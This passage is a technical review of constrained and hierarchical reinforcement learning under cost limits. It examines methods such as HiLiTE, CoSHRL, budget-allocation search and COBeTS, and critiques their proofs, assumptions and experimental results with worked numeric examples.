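An agent can learn B from ordinary experience. After moving to a new state, it shifts its estimate for that state towards the state's cost plus the estimate for the previous state. This is the usual learning rule run in reverse. Bayes' rule justifies it by giving the probability of each possible previous state from the forward transition probabilities and how often the agent visits each state in the long run.

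B(s) is an average over all the ways of reaching s. If half the episodes reach a doorway with a cost of 20 and half with no cost, B is 10 for all of them, and the policy treats them alike. Unlike Geibel's enlarged state, the method therefore does not track the cost a particular episode has incurred.

Satija and colleagues prove that if a policy meets the limit, so does the next one, provided the change in each state is small enough. Measured as the share of probability that moves from some actions to others, the change may be at most

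(d − V_C(s₀)) / (2 m T²)

where m is the highest cost of a step and T the length of the episode. In their grid world the limit is 20, a pit costs 10 and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. Even starting from a policy with no cost at all, an update could move only 0.000025 of the probability in any state. The proof uses nothing but the size of the change, so it would hold for any equally small update, with or without the test on each state. In practice the researchers start from a random policy, use larger updates and, when the policy breaks the limit, switch to updates that only reduce cost. They acknowledge a gap between their assumptions and their implementation. Costs in their experiments mostly stayed within the limit after an early phase, but in one task some runs got stuck with a policy that broke it.

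### The manager's test and the worker's reward in HiLiTE

HiLiTE applies the same idea at decision epochs. Let C(s) be the expected cost of the option the manager picks in s. The manager adds the expected cost of all options so far to the expected cost of all options to come. Both sums include the current option, so it subtracts C(s) once and compares the result with d:

B(s) + V_C(s) − C(s) ≤ d

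None of these costs is discounted. The limit appears only in this test, and the worker maximises its own expected reward minus λ times its expected cost. This λ sets the weight of cost relative to reward on the way to a subgoal. It serves a different purpose from a multiplier that rises until the whole policy meets the limit.

The worker receives a positive reward only when it reaches the subgoal, and zero otherwise. Hierarchical agents more often use a reward based on distance to the subgoal, but a worker that is also penalized for cost could then collect most of that reward by getting close and stopping in front of a pit. The new reward removes this partial credit, but the worker can still have an incentive to give up. If reaching the subgoal is worth 100, λ is 5 and each pit has a cost of 10, every pit on the route subtracts 50 from the total. The worker then gains 50 by crossing one pit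 to reach the subgoal, gains nothing by crossing two, and does better by standing still if there are three. The second objection to budgets therefore also applies to HiLiTE when λ is too high.

Giving the worker a single λ also limits the manager, which can choose where the worker goes but can't make it take a faster, higher-cost route there, even late in an episode when much of the limit is left. The manager can use the spare cost only by choosing a different subgoal whose route is worth the extra cost. ITES also sets no budgets for its worker, and it has a similar restriction because the worker's safety term has a fixed weight.

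HiLiTE's backward values involve an approximation that the single-level method does not need. To reduce noise, Pankayaraj and Varakantham replace the actual cost of each past option with the worker's estimate from the state where the option began. That estimate does not depend on where the option ended. For example, a corridor option might reach the far door at no cost nine times in ten, and otherwise bump into things ten times and end up back at the near door. The estimate is 1 in both cases, although a robot that has returned to the near door has incurred a cost of 10.

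### Averaging the test over states

Satija and colleagues require their test to hold in every state. Pankayaraj and Varakantham's constraint for HiLiTE requires it to hold only on average over the states the manager visits in the long run. A manager can therefore meet the limit under one version and not the other.

The version for every state includes the original limit as a special case, because no cost has been incurred in the start state and the sum there is V_C(s₀). In other states the test can be stricter than necessary. With a limit of 30, a manager may toss a coin between a route that costs 50 and one that costs nothing, since the expected cost is 25. But any later state on the costly route has a sum of 50, which exceeds the limit. Satija and colleagues accept this and note that their final policy may earn less reward than the best one that meets the original limit.

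An average avoids this strictness but introduces a different error. Let N be the number of decision epochs in an episode and X its total cost. An episode with N epochs contributes N visits to the average, and each visit counts the cost of the whole episode, so the average equals

E[N X] / E[N] = E[X] + Cov(N, X) / E[N]

Long episodes get more weight than short ones. If long episodes cost less, the covariance between length and cost is negative, and the average is lower than the true expected cost.

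Suppose the limit is 30 and the manager takes a shortcut in half its episodes, with one option that costs 80, and a detour in the other half, with four options that cost nothing. Its expected cost is 40, so it fails the test in the start state. It passes the averaged test, however, because E[N X] is 0.5 × 1 × 80 = 40 and an episode has 2.5 decision epochs on average, which gives 40 / 2.5 = 16.

Satija and colleagues prove that the average is an upper bound on the expected cost of an episode, but their proof counts a full horizon of further steps from every state, even one near the end of an episode. HiLiTE's forward cost stops when the episode ends, so the bound does not carry over. HiLiTE's test environments also contain exactly these high-cost shortcuts and low-cost detours. The error disappears if the manager settles on one route, because N and X then hardly vary. It matters most during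 training, while the manager is still mixing routes.

An average also gives less guidance than a test in each state. The manager can rule out options in a state where the test fails, but if an average is too high, something else has to determine which choices to change.

### The ergodicity assumptions

Backward values make sense only if each state has a well-defined long-run frequency. This holds if the process is ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps returning to each. In a two-level agent, the states where options start depend on the manager, and the states where the manager chooses depend on the workers. Pankayaraj and Varakantham therefore have to establish ergodicity at both levels.

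They assume that each of the worker's options ends after a limited number of steps, whether or not it reaches its subgoal, and that options start from a fixed mixture of the states that all possible managers would visit. If an option lasts at most M steps and visits state s with probability α, the expected time between visits to s is then at most M/α. For an option of up to 20 steps and a state visited in one run in a hundred, that is at most 2,000 steps. The argument for the manager uses this bound to prove that ordinary forward experience is enough to estimate backward values at the upper level.

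The assumption about a time limit is easy to satisfy. The one about starting states is harder, because real training data come from the current manager. If the manager has stopped sending the robot to the north room, there will be little data on options that start there. The model also treats an option's duration and its stopping state as independent, but they may not be, as in the blocked corridor example. This matters little while costs are undiscounted, because duration then doesn't affect how they are weighted.

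Pankayaraj and Varakantham say that these results let them use the earlier method's safety guarantees. But the guarantee for successive policies applies to two policies in the same environment, and a manager's environment changes while its workers are still learning.

### HiLiTE in Four Rooms, Grid and Puddle

The 2023 experiments compare HiLiTE with three baselines: the method of Satija and colleagues, a Lyapunov-based method that also turns the limit into conditions on individual states, and a hierarchical agent with no constraint. In every environment, stepping onto a pit or puddle has a cost of 10.

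In Four Rooms, the agent earns 1,000 for reaching the goal, and the limit of 30 allows three pits on average. The direct route crosses many pits. Neither single-level method kept to the limit, while HiLiTE found a roundabout path and earned as much as the unconstrained agent. In Grid, the goal is worth 5,000 if the agent picks up a key first and 1,000 otherwise. With limits of 60 and 90, both single-level methods kept to the limit but earned far less than HiLiTE. With either three or seven subgoals, HiLiTE earned nearly as much as the unconstrained agent.

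Puddle has continuous positions. Its cost limit is 20 in the text but 30 in the plot's heading. The method of Satija and colleagues failed to reach the goal. The Lyapunov method did well at first but exceeded the limit, and it stopped reaching the goal as it learned to stay within the limit. HiLiTE earned more reward than either method, with a cost below 20.

These results, shown as training curves, are good evidence that subgoals help an agent explore under a cost limit. They are weaker evidence about where the limit should apply. No baseline assigns budgets to the options, so the experiments do not test the three objections, and no baseline uses a multiplier at the option level. It is also unclear how much the manager's test contributes. In Grid, HiLiTE's cost was well below both limits, which suggests that the test seldom held cost down. The worker's own cost penalty may have been the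 main reason cost stayed low.

### Planning with learned costs in CoSHRL

CoSHRL replaces the learned manager with a search. Its worker is trained to travel between nearby points as quickly as possible, without taking cost into account. For each pair of nearby points, a separate network learns to predict the probability of each of a fixed set of possible trip costs, so the planner has the full cost distribution as well as the average.

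To let the planner control the cost of the worst outcomes, Lu and colleagues require the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the whole path's cost to be at most the limit. CVaR at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.1 it is the average over the worst tenth, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary expected cost.

The search adapts RRT*, a standard planning algorithm that grows a tree of paths from the start:

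1. The planner picks a random point and finds the points of the tree that lie near it.
2. For each of these, it adds the cost distributions of all segments back to the start, plus that of the new segment, and computes the CVaR of the total.
3. It rejects connections that would exceed the limit and chooses the one that gives the shortest path to the new point.
4. It reroutes other nearby points through the new one where this shortens their path and keeps it within the limit.

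When the search ends, the worker follows the best path to the goal, waypoint by waypoint. It needs no budget, because the planner has already estimated the cost of each trip between waypoints. If the quickest way between two waypoints crosses a hazard, the planner can still steer the agent around it by adding a third waypoint to one side. HiLiTE cannot do this because it has only a handful of fixed subgoals, so it needs a worker that avoids cost by itself. Changing the cost limit requires a new search but no retraining.

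Lu and colleagues state a theorem that this search is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the reward of the best path found converges to the highest possible, with probability 1, as the number of sampled points grows. Every path the search returns also meets the limit. The theorem requires the radius that counts as "nearby" to be large enough. In a two-dimensional maze with 100 square units of free space, this radius is about 9.8 × √(log n / n) after n samples, or 0.8 units after 1,000. The theorem also requires that paths slightly further from obstacles than the best one cost only slightly more than the limit. These results apply to the learned costs, so if the network underestimates a hazard, the search converges to a path that is too costly.

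The optimality claim is surprising because the search tree keeps only one route to each point, the shortest one that passes the test. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are two routes to a doorway, a short one with a cost of 8 and a long one with no cost. A hazard in the room beyond adds 5 to any route, so only the long route stays within the limit. But the tree will replace it with the short one, which is within the limit as far as the doorway. Unless the search has already reached the goal by then, it may never find the path that works. The theorem's conditions do not obviously exclude such a map.

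### When the costs of segments are not independent

The planner combines cost distributions by convolution. To find the probability that two segments cost 10 in total, it multiplies the probability that the first costs 0 by the probability that the second costs 10, does the same for every other split of the 10, and adds the products. Multiplying is correct only if the two costs are independent, a condition Lu and colleagues don't state when they present convolution as the way to add random variables.

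The costs of consecutive segments are independent if the worker always arrives at the waypoint between them in exactly the same state. Independence fails when arrivals differ in a way that affects both costs. For example, a robot that enters one segment too fast may also enter the next too fast. The state may also omit something that affects both costs, such as whether someone mopped the floors that morning.

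Suppose two segments each cost 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If they are independent, both are costly in 1% of runs and exactly one is in 18%. The worst tenth of runs then consists of 1% that cost 20 and 9% that cost 10, so the CVaR at level 0.1 is 11. If a wet floor makes both segments costly in the same runs, a tenth of the runs cost 20 and the CVaR is 20. A planner that assumes independence would still accept this path under a limit of 12. Assuming independence can also overestimate the CVaR. If a robot that slips once drives carefully afterwards, so that the segments are never both costly in the same run, the CVaR is 10.

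Expected cost is 2 in all three cases, because averages add up whether or not the costs are independent. CoSHRL's limits on expected cost therefore do not require independence, but its limits on CVaR, its main advantage over HiLiTE, do.

### How often CoSHRL exceeded the limit

The 2024 experiments use a maze with two hazardous areas. In the simpler version, each step in a hazard has a fixed cost of 1. At limits of 4, 7 and 10, the share of runs that exceeded the limit was 4%, 6% and 6%, and nearly all runs reached the goal. Two single-level constrained methods almost never reached it. Since the cost per step is fixed, most of the excess probably comes from errors in the learned costs or from a worker that strays from the planned route. In a second environment, where the agent sees only camera images, 2%, 4% and 5% of runs exceeded limits of 0, 4 and 8.

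In the other version of the maze, each hazardous step costs 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The limit is 10, and the table shows averages over 100 runs. SORB is an earlier planner that ignores cost.

| Planner | Expected cost | CVaR at the level it limits | CVaR at 0.1 | Runs over 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 7.90 | 8.47 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 6.68 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.6 |
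| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 6.47 | 12.11 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB | 8.06 | none | 15.14 | 30.5% | 53.0 |

CoSHRL met the two looser limits but exceeded the strictest, with 12.11 against a limit of 10. Lu and colleagues attribute the miss to the network's fixed set of possible costs, which cuts off the rare, very high ones. The figure is an average over only ten runs, so one unusually bad run could account for much of the excess. Dependence between segments is a less likely explanation, because the environment draws the cost of each hazardous step separately. These separate draws also make the experiment an easy test of the independence assumption. A hazard that persists across segments, such as a floor that is wet all day, would be a harder test.

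CoSHRL also plans the route before the run begins, so the worker still heads for the remaining waypoints even if the first half costs 8 of the 10. The planner could search again from the current position with the remaining 2 as the new limit, but there may be no path within that limit, which is the problem that Brahmanage and Kumar describe.

Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related planner that does not limit the total cost. It also connects waypoints using learned distances and costs, but it removes any segment whose predicted cost is above a cutoff. This avoids having to add distributions, but it doesn't bound the total, since ten segments just under a cutoff of 2 can cost almost 20. Their worker learns to avoid cost, but its cost limit serves only as a soft penalty because, as they point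 out, each goal is in effect a different task. On their hardest single-agent problems, average cost was 3.09 with the planner and 4.19 for the same worker without it. On easy problems the two were about equal.

Recent results for single-level agents suggest that the missed CVaR limit is part of a wider problem. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured costs in the worst tenth of episodes for five standard methods on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 (*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*). On one task, a method's cost averaged 19 over all episodes but 139 over the worst tenth. HiLiTE's test and cost curves concern expected cost, so neither would show a tail like this.

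Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint, including one that learns a cost distribution for each state and action, much as CoSHRL does for each trip. On navigation tasks with many hazards, reward fell to almost nothing, while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of more than about 130. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within the limit and kept their reward. They suggest that the results differ because episodes that are both safe and rewarding are more common in some tasks than in others. Such episodes seem to be common in CoSHRL's maze, where tightening α from 0.9 to 0.1 made the path less than 2% longer. Its planner has not been tested in a maze where avoiding the hazards means giving up most of the reward.

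## Giving each option its own cost budget

A shared cost limit makes options depend on one another. How carefully a robot should drive down the corridor depends on how much cost it will incur in the loading bay, and its best route through the loading bay depends on how much of the limit remains after the corridor. If each option has its own budget, each becomes a separate constrained problem. Engineers can then plan the options one at a time, check each against its budget, and reuse an option in any plan that allows it the same budget. Once a planner finds budgets that fit within the limit, it has a usable plan and can use any remaining time to look for a better way to divide the limit.

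*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* builds safety rules into each skill. These rules don't need to be divided among the skills, because following them in one skill uses up nothing that the others need. Under a limit on total cost, however, any cost one option incurs leaves less for the others.

*Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues, 1998) separated large resource-allocation problems in this way. These problems consist of many tasks that compete for the same resources, but work on one task never changes the state of another. Options are harder to separate because each one starts in the state where the previous one ended.

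### Activities that share one limit

Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, divide a cost limit among options in a known environment. In a stochastic shortest path problem, an agent whose actions have random outcomes tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The constrained version minimises one cost, such as time, while limiting others, such as damage or fuel. The costs are not discounted.

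The hierarchical version has two levels. The upper level moves between events, such as arriving at a door, by choosing activities, such as going to that door. Each activity is a shortest path problem with its own states, actions and goal. An activity is therefore a kind of option, and the upper-level plan is the manager.

In their example, a robot has to leave a burning building with six rooms. The hallways are always clear, but each door has a 0.1 probability of being locked, in which case the robot must go another way. The robot should get out as fast as possible while keeping its expected fire damage at or below a limit Δ. If L(E) is the probability that the plan executes activity E, and g(E) is the activity's expected damage once it starts, the constraint is

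Σ L(E) g(E) ≤ Δ

This is the sum of option costs from the unrolled cost equation, with γ = 1 and the terms grouped by activity instead of by decision epoch. Suppose the limit is 5, the robot always goes to a door at an expected damage of 3, and it needs a detour only if the door is locked, which has probability 0.1. A detour with an expected damage of 20 then adds 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the plan just meets the limit. Because of the weights, an unlikely activity can have a budget several times larger than the limit for the whole plan.

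A second condition requires each activity to start with the same distribution over states in which the previous one ended. Without it, a planner could send the robot through the safe side of a wide doorway in one activity and start the next from the fast side. Because of this condition, separate budgets don't make the activities fully independent. Changing one activity's budget may change where it ends, and every later activity then needs a new plan. Hong and Williams therefore plan each activity only after those that lead to it, which is possible only if the plan has no loops. If every activity ends in a single state, such as the square in front of a door, the condition holds automatically and each activity can be planned separately.

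### Stingy and generous budgets

Hong and Williams use a robot's walk to the first door to show why the division of the budget matters. If the walk gets a small budget, the robot takes a cautious route, which wastes time if the remaining activities cause little damage anyway. If the walk gets a large budget, the robot must be cautious in the other activities, where the budget might have been more useful.

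An invented example illustrates both losses. Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot always executes two activities. The walk to the door takes 40 steps with no damage or 25 steps with a damage of 6. The rest of the route takes 60 steps with no damage, 54 with a damage of 4, or 50 with a damage of 10.

| Budget for the walk | Budget for the rest | Total time | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 40 + 54 = 94 | 4 |
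| 6 | 4 | 25 + 54 = 79 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 + 60 = 85 | 6 |

Both of the worse divisions leave part of the limit unused. A budget of 2 is too small for the walk to use at all, and a budget of 10 is more than the walk can use.

### Searching over allocations

With two activities, the possible allocations form a rectangle with one side for each budget. With more activities they form a box with more dimensions, in which each side runs from 0 to at most Δ divided by the activity's lowest probability. The box contains infinitely many points, so Hong and Williams search it by branch and bound, a method that discards whole regions at once:

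1. For a given box, the planner computes a time that no plan in it can beat. It takes a lower bound on the time of each activity, counts each activity's damage at the lowest value in the box, and lets the upper level choose among activities on these optimistic terms.
2. It then looks for an actual plan in the box, using the policies it has found for the activities and their true expected times and damages. If the upper level can combine them within the limit, the result is a usable plan.
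3. It takes the box with the lowest optimistic time, splits it in half along its longest side, and repeats the first two steps for both halves.
4. It stops when the best plan so far is close enough to the lowest optimistic time.

Every plan from the second step meets the limit, so the planner can stop at any time after it has found one. The search gets harder as the number of activities grows. With 12 activities, halving every side of the box once gives 4,096 smaller boxes.

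The planner still uses Lagrange multipliers to solve each activity within its budget. Hong and Williams allow only deterministic policies, which they consider easier to explain and more reliable in applications such as aviation. This restriction can leave a duality gap, as in the example of the fast and slow options. A second stage closes the gap by trying the next-best policies at the final multiplier, one at a time, until it reaches the best one that stays within the budget. A parameter l caps the number of policies it tries.

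Hong and Williams prove that the search converges to the best deterministic plan if the planner computes the optimistic times with infinite l. Their proof relies on there being finitely many deterministic policies, and so finitely many possible combinations of activity costs. A small enough box therefore contains at most one combination. With infinite l, the optimistic time for such a box equals the true time of its plan, or infinity if the plan breaks the limit. If l is finite, the optimistic time may stay too low however small the box becomes, so the planner may never confirm that its best plan is optimal, although that plan still meets the limit.

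### How quickly the search found good plans

The experiments use the burning building, which has 18,644 states when its rooms are joined into one grid. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.85 and to either side otherwise, and each hazardous square causes damage of 50. Hong and Williams compare their search with mixed-integer linear programming, which plans for the whole grid at once and finds the optimal deterministic policy. Mixed-integer linear programming took between 127 and 405 seconds, depending on the limit.

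The table shows the best plan the allocation search had found after 20% of that time. The plan's expected evacuation times are derived from the optimal times and the reported gaps.

| Damage limit | Optimal time | Time of the search's plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145.71 | 145.71 | 0.00% |
| 0.1 | 145.64 | 145.71 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 145.11 | 145.21 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 144.70 | 145.21 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 143.48 | 145.19 | 1.19% |
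| 8 | 142.68 | 145.16 | 1.74% |
| 10 | 142.18 | 142.24 | 0.04% |

The search had a usable plan at every limit by this point, which supports the claim that budgets make feasible plans available early. (After 10% of the time it had one at only two of the seven limits.)

The small gaps are less impressive given how little the limit affects evacuation time. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 10 shortens the optimal evacuation by only 2.4%, so a gap of 1.74% is most of the improvement that using the limit better could bring. At limits of 1, 2, 5 and 8, the search's plans all take about 145.2 steps, slightly longer than the best plan for a limit of 1. At the larger limits, the search had quickly found a safe plan but had not yet used the extra allowance to shorten it much. After half of the solver's time, the gap at a limit of 8 had fallen to 0.45%, while the gap at 5 was still 1.19%.

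All these runs used l = 0, so the optimality theorem does not apply to them. Hong and Williams did not try dividing the limit evenly or using a single multiplier over the same activities. The speed may therefore come more from planning one room at a time than from how the search divides the limit.

### COBeTS and the remaining budget

Hong and Williams fix the budgets before the robot moves. Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS), a planner by Jamgochian and colleagues, updates its budget during the run. It plans from a belief, a probability distribution over the states the robot might be in.

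Whenever an option ends, COBeTS builds a search tree from the current belief. Each simulation picks options one after another, running each to its end in a model of the environment, up to a maximum depth. The search favours options with a high estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. After each simulation, dual ascent adjusts λ by comparing the cost of the option that currently looks best with the remaining budget. When the search ends, COBeTS stops using λ and chooses the option with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the remaining budget.

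Searching over options makes the tree much smaller. If every node has 10 branches, a tree that looks 20 steps ahead has 10²⁰ paths when each branch is a single step, but only 10⁴ when each branch is an option that lasts 5 steps. The search can therefore consider many more options than there are primitive actions. COBeTS also limits the tree's size by adding branches to a node gradually, as the number of visits to that node grows.

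After each primitive step, COBeTS subtracts the step's expected cost c from the remaining budget and divides by γ:

new budget = (old budget − c) / γ

The division is necessary because the new budget applies to costs discounted from the next step onwards. For example, suppose γ = 0.9, the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0.1. The new budget is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. This is correct, since a cost of 1 at the next step counts as only 0.9 towards the original limit. If C_past is the discounted cost of all steps before epoch e, repeating the update gives

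budget at epoch e = (d − C_past) / γ^(tₑ)

COBeTS passes all that remains of the cost limit to the next option, whereas Hong and Williams give each activity a share of the limit.

### Local and global feasibility

Jamgochian and colleagues define three properties. Let Q_C(b, o) be the expected discounted cost of choosing option o in belief b:

- An option is locally feasible for a budget if Q_C(b, o) is at most that budget.
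- An option at epoch e is one-step globally feasible if C_past + γ^(tₑ) Q_C(b, o) ≤ d.
- A policy is globally feasible if its expected discounted cost from the initial belief is at most d, which is the original constraint.

The paper then states three propositions. Proposition 1 is that planning over beliefs gives every policy the same expected reward and cost as the original problem with hidden states, which extends an earlier result for rewards to costs. Proposition 2 is that an option that is locally feasible for the remaining budget is also one-step globally feasible if that budget is not negative. This follows from multiplying both sides of Q_C(b, o) ≤ (d − C_past) / γ^(tₑ) by γ^(tₑ) and then adding C_past to both sides. Proposition 3 is that COBeTS is globally feasible if all its options are locally feasible for the non-negative budgets it assigns them. This follows from applying Proposition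 2 at every epoch.

In the formulas, Q_C includes all costs to the end of the episode, but the paper's informal description mentions only the time an option is in control. The strength of Proposition 3 depends on which is meant.

If the options keep their budgets, Proposition 3 would make COBeTS safe no matter how short its search is. Otherwise, the multiplier still steers the search towards lower cost, but safety is not guaranteed. A monitor could then stop an option that is about to break the limit and plan again, but Jamgochian and colleagues warn that by then the robot may be in a state from which no safe plan exists.

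### COBeTS in four tasks

In LightDark, the task mentioned earlier, a robot on a line incurs cost beyond position 12. The robot starts near position 2 but does not know exactly where it is. It earns 100 if it stops within 1 of position 0, loses 100 if it stops anywhere else, and loses 1 for each step. Its position readings are most accurate around position 10, so it benefits from moving away from the goal first. An immediate jump of 10 would put the robot beyond position 12 about half the time, for an expected cost of about 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.1.

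In one task, COBeTS can choose among options that go straight to the goal or locate the robot first, with different degrees of caution. The other tasks are storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks (Spillpoint) and two versions of a task in which a cleaning robot must find its way past a forbidden area (Roomba). The table compares COBeTS with CPFT-DPW, the method it extends, which searches over primitive actions.

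| Task | Cost limit | COBeTS reward | COBeTS cost | CPFT-DPW reward | CPFT-DPW cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 0.1 | 68.6 | 0.027 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Spillpoint | 0.000001 | 3.40 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Roomba with bumper | 0.1 | 5.73 | 0.038 | −4.76 | 0.036 |
| Roomba with lidar | 0.1 | 5.23 | 0.020 | −4.57 | 0 |

A second flat planner, CPOMCPOW, earned no more reward in three of the tasks, and its average cost in Spillpoint was ten times the limit. In the Roomba tasks, neither flat planner searched far enough ahead to find the goal, so the robot wandered and lost reward with every step.

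The cost averages are less certain than the differences in reward. The cost for the Roomba with a bumper is 0.038 ± 0.038 over 50 runs. If ±0.038 is the standard error, a single costly run would produce exactly this result, and two more such runs would have pushed the average above the limit. Spillpoint had only 10 runs, too few to test a limit of one in a million.

COBeTS also benefits in this comparison from hand-written options. One Roomba option already keeps the robot away from the forbidden area, while the flat planners have to find a way to avoid it. The large differences in reward therefore show the value of good options but provide little evidence about the budgets. A version of COBeTS without the budget update would have been a more informative baseline.

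A separate LightDark test is closer to the propositions. It restricted COBeTS to three options, all feasible from the initial belief, and varied the number of simulations. COBeTS kept its average cost within the limit even with very few simulations, whereas CPFT-DPW needed many more. But the test is easy, because even a poor choice is likely to be safe when all the options available at the start are safe.

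In a third test they added many more options, some of which performed three random actions. COBeTS still found good plans even though the options far outnumbered the seven primitive actions, as expected from the estimate of tree size. They consider having to write the options by hand a significant limitation.

### Value as a function of the budget

COBeTS and the allocation search both have to estimate an option's value under a given budget. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) calculates this value for every budget at once. In its budgeted decision processes, the value V(s, b) depends on the state s and the expected cost b that the agent may still incur.

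In the earlier choice between a fast option (reward 10, cost 4) and a slow one (reward 6, cost 0), a deterministic manager earns 6 for any budget b below 4 and 10 for any budget of 4 or more. A manager that may randomise can choose the fast option with probability b/4, so it earns 6 + b up to b = 4. Boutilier and Lu prove that with randomisation the value never falls as the budget grows, and that each extra unit of budget adds no more value than the one before. Here each unit adds 1 until the budget reaches 4, which matches the Lagrange multiplier found earlier.

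The agent chooses an action together with a budget b(s′) for every state s′ that might follow. In the deterministic version, the value is the maximum of

r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′, b(s′)) ] subject to c(s, a) + γ E[ b(s′) ] ≤ b

With options instead of actions, R(s, o), C(s, o) and γ^τ replace r(s, a), c(s, a) and γ.

The budgets need to fit only on average, so the agent may have a larger budget after an unlucky outcome than it had before. Brahmanage and Kumar's update also allows this, but it divides spare budget differently. In the earlier example, an action leads with equal probability to state A, where at least 4 more cost is unavoidable, or to state B, where none is. A budget of 3 therefore leaves 1 to spare on average. Brahmanage and Kumar's update adds 1 to the minimum in both states, giving budgets of 5 and 1. If each extra unit of budget earns 1 reward in A and 3 in B, the average gain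 is 2. Boutilier and Lu's method would put all the spare budget into B, giving budgets of 4 and 2, which still average 3. The average gain is then 3.

To find such divisions, Boutilier and Lu give each part of the budget to the state where it adds the most reward per unit, then to the next best, until the budget runs out. They prove that this greedy rule is optimal. The main difficulty is that the number of linear segments in V(s, ·) can grow exponentially with the horizon. In a 15-state model of an online shopper, computing V over a 50-step horizon took 1,055 seconds and produced about 3,066 segments per state. Merging nearly parallel segments in the first 45 rounds and computing the last five exactly reduced the time to 29 seconds, with a maximum error of 0.21 in values of up to about 60.

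### What happens when budgets become hard limits

Boutilier and Lu applied the same greedy rule to an advertiser who divides a budget among many customers. With 1,000 customers at different stages of a purchase, the rule earned 8% to 13% more than dividing the budget equally, depending on the total budget. This is direct evidence that the division matters, but the gain may not carry over to options. The customers, like the tasks of Meuleau and colleagues, act independently and at the same time, while options run in sequence and each one affects where the next starts.

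Another experiment by Boutilier and Lu shows how much less a policy earns when it treats an expected budget as a limit on each run. The first policy gave each customer an expected budget of 10. Average spending was 10.01, but the standard deviation was 15.24 and about a third of the customers went over their budget. A stricter policy, which gives each customer only what remains of that customer's own budget after every step, earned 6,329, compared with 18,110 for the first policy. With a tenth of the total budget, it earned 4,106, compared with 8,210.

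The overruns mostly cancel out over many customers. In 30 trials with 1,000 customers, total spending exceeded the total budget 13 times, by as much as 11.7%. Redividing the remaining budget at every step prevented this in all 100 trials, with almost no loss of value. In a much larger model based on real advertising data, the same remedy reduced value by about 12% at the tighter of two budgets, and the strict policy did almost as well as the original one. The value lost to strict budgets therefore depends on how much spending varies.

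A delivery robot makes only a few option calls in an episode, so its overruns have less chance to cancel out than those of an advertiser with 1,000 customers. If the robot's cost limit applies to each episode, it needs to reallocate its budget or accept stricter options.

### Learning options that take a budget as input

Boutilier and Lu's method requires a finite number of states and a known model. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to learn the same kind of value function. The network takes the state and a budget as inputs and estimates the reward and cost of each choice. The policy outputs both an action and the budget for the next step. If the current budget falls between the costs of two efficient choices, the policy randomises between them so that the expected cost equals the budget. Each training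 episode starts with a randomly chosen budget, so the network learns both cautious and bold behaviour.

Carrara and colleagues also prove that this kind of learning lacks the standard guarantee of convergence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, repeated updates converge because each exact update reduces the largest error by at least the factor γ. Here a tiny error in cost can cause a large error in reward. Suppose the budget is 0 and a choice with a reward of 10 really costs 0.01. If the network estimates its cost as 0, the estimated value jumps from 0 to 10. The researchers still observed convergence in their experiments on spoken dialogue and simulated driving. They conjecture that the guarantee returns if reward changes by less than 1/γ − 1 per unit of cost. This condition is demanding, since with γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.01 reward per unit of cost.

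Like the policy of Brahmanage and Kumar, a worker built this way could serve many budgets without retraining. Recent work with language models suggests the same. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent's text input at each turn includes the initial and remaining budgets, which may limit steps, tokens (the units of text that the model processes) or calls to outside programs. The trained agents adjusted their behaviour to budgets and environments that were not used in training. However, they have only one level, so no manager has to divide the budget.

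### Learning to divide a budget

*Sequential Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025), trains a manager to divide a budget. In one of its problems, an advertiser wants to spread a message through a social network and can recruit a fixed number of people over several rounds. The manager decides how many to recruit in each round, and the worker chooses the people. The manager's option is the budget, and the worker receives only a signal to continue or stop.

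During training, the manager's values depended on how well the worker chose, which in turn depended on the manager's budgets. With a standard learning rule at both levels, the value estimates tended to diverge. Feng, Yu and colleagues therefore divide the budget evenly during the first half of training, while the worker learns, and only then let the manager choose. They also train the manager on the total reward that followed each choice, rather than on its estimates of later reward.

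A worker may need more guidance than a budget alone. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026), the manager chooses a subgoal first and then a budget for it. Searching over every pair of subgoal and budget would take a lot of computation, so the planner searches only over subgoals and a separate network picks the budget. This is a practical answer to the objection that budgets give a manager too many pairs to consider.

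Further experiments tested whether the budget should depend on the subgoal. On a task of planning routes over several days with a limited travel budget, the manager scored 17.03 when its budgets did not depend on the subgoal and 22.75 when they did, a gain of about two and a half standard errors of the difference. On the social-network task, the score rose from 309.52 to 314.65, which is within the noise. Matching budgets to subgoals seems to help when some subgoals need much more effort than others, as distant regions do in route planning.

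*Deliberate Practice* (2026) also divides a budget among a robot's skills, but that budget covers practice trials, not the cost of using each skill. The robot chooses which skills to train so that its later plans work as well as possible.

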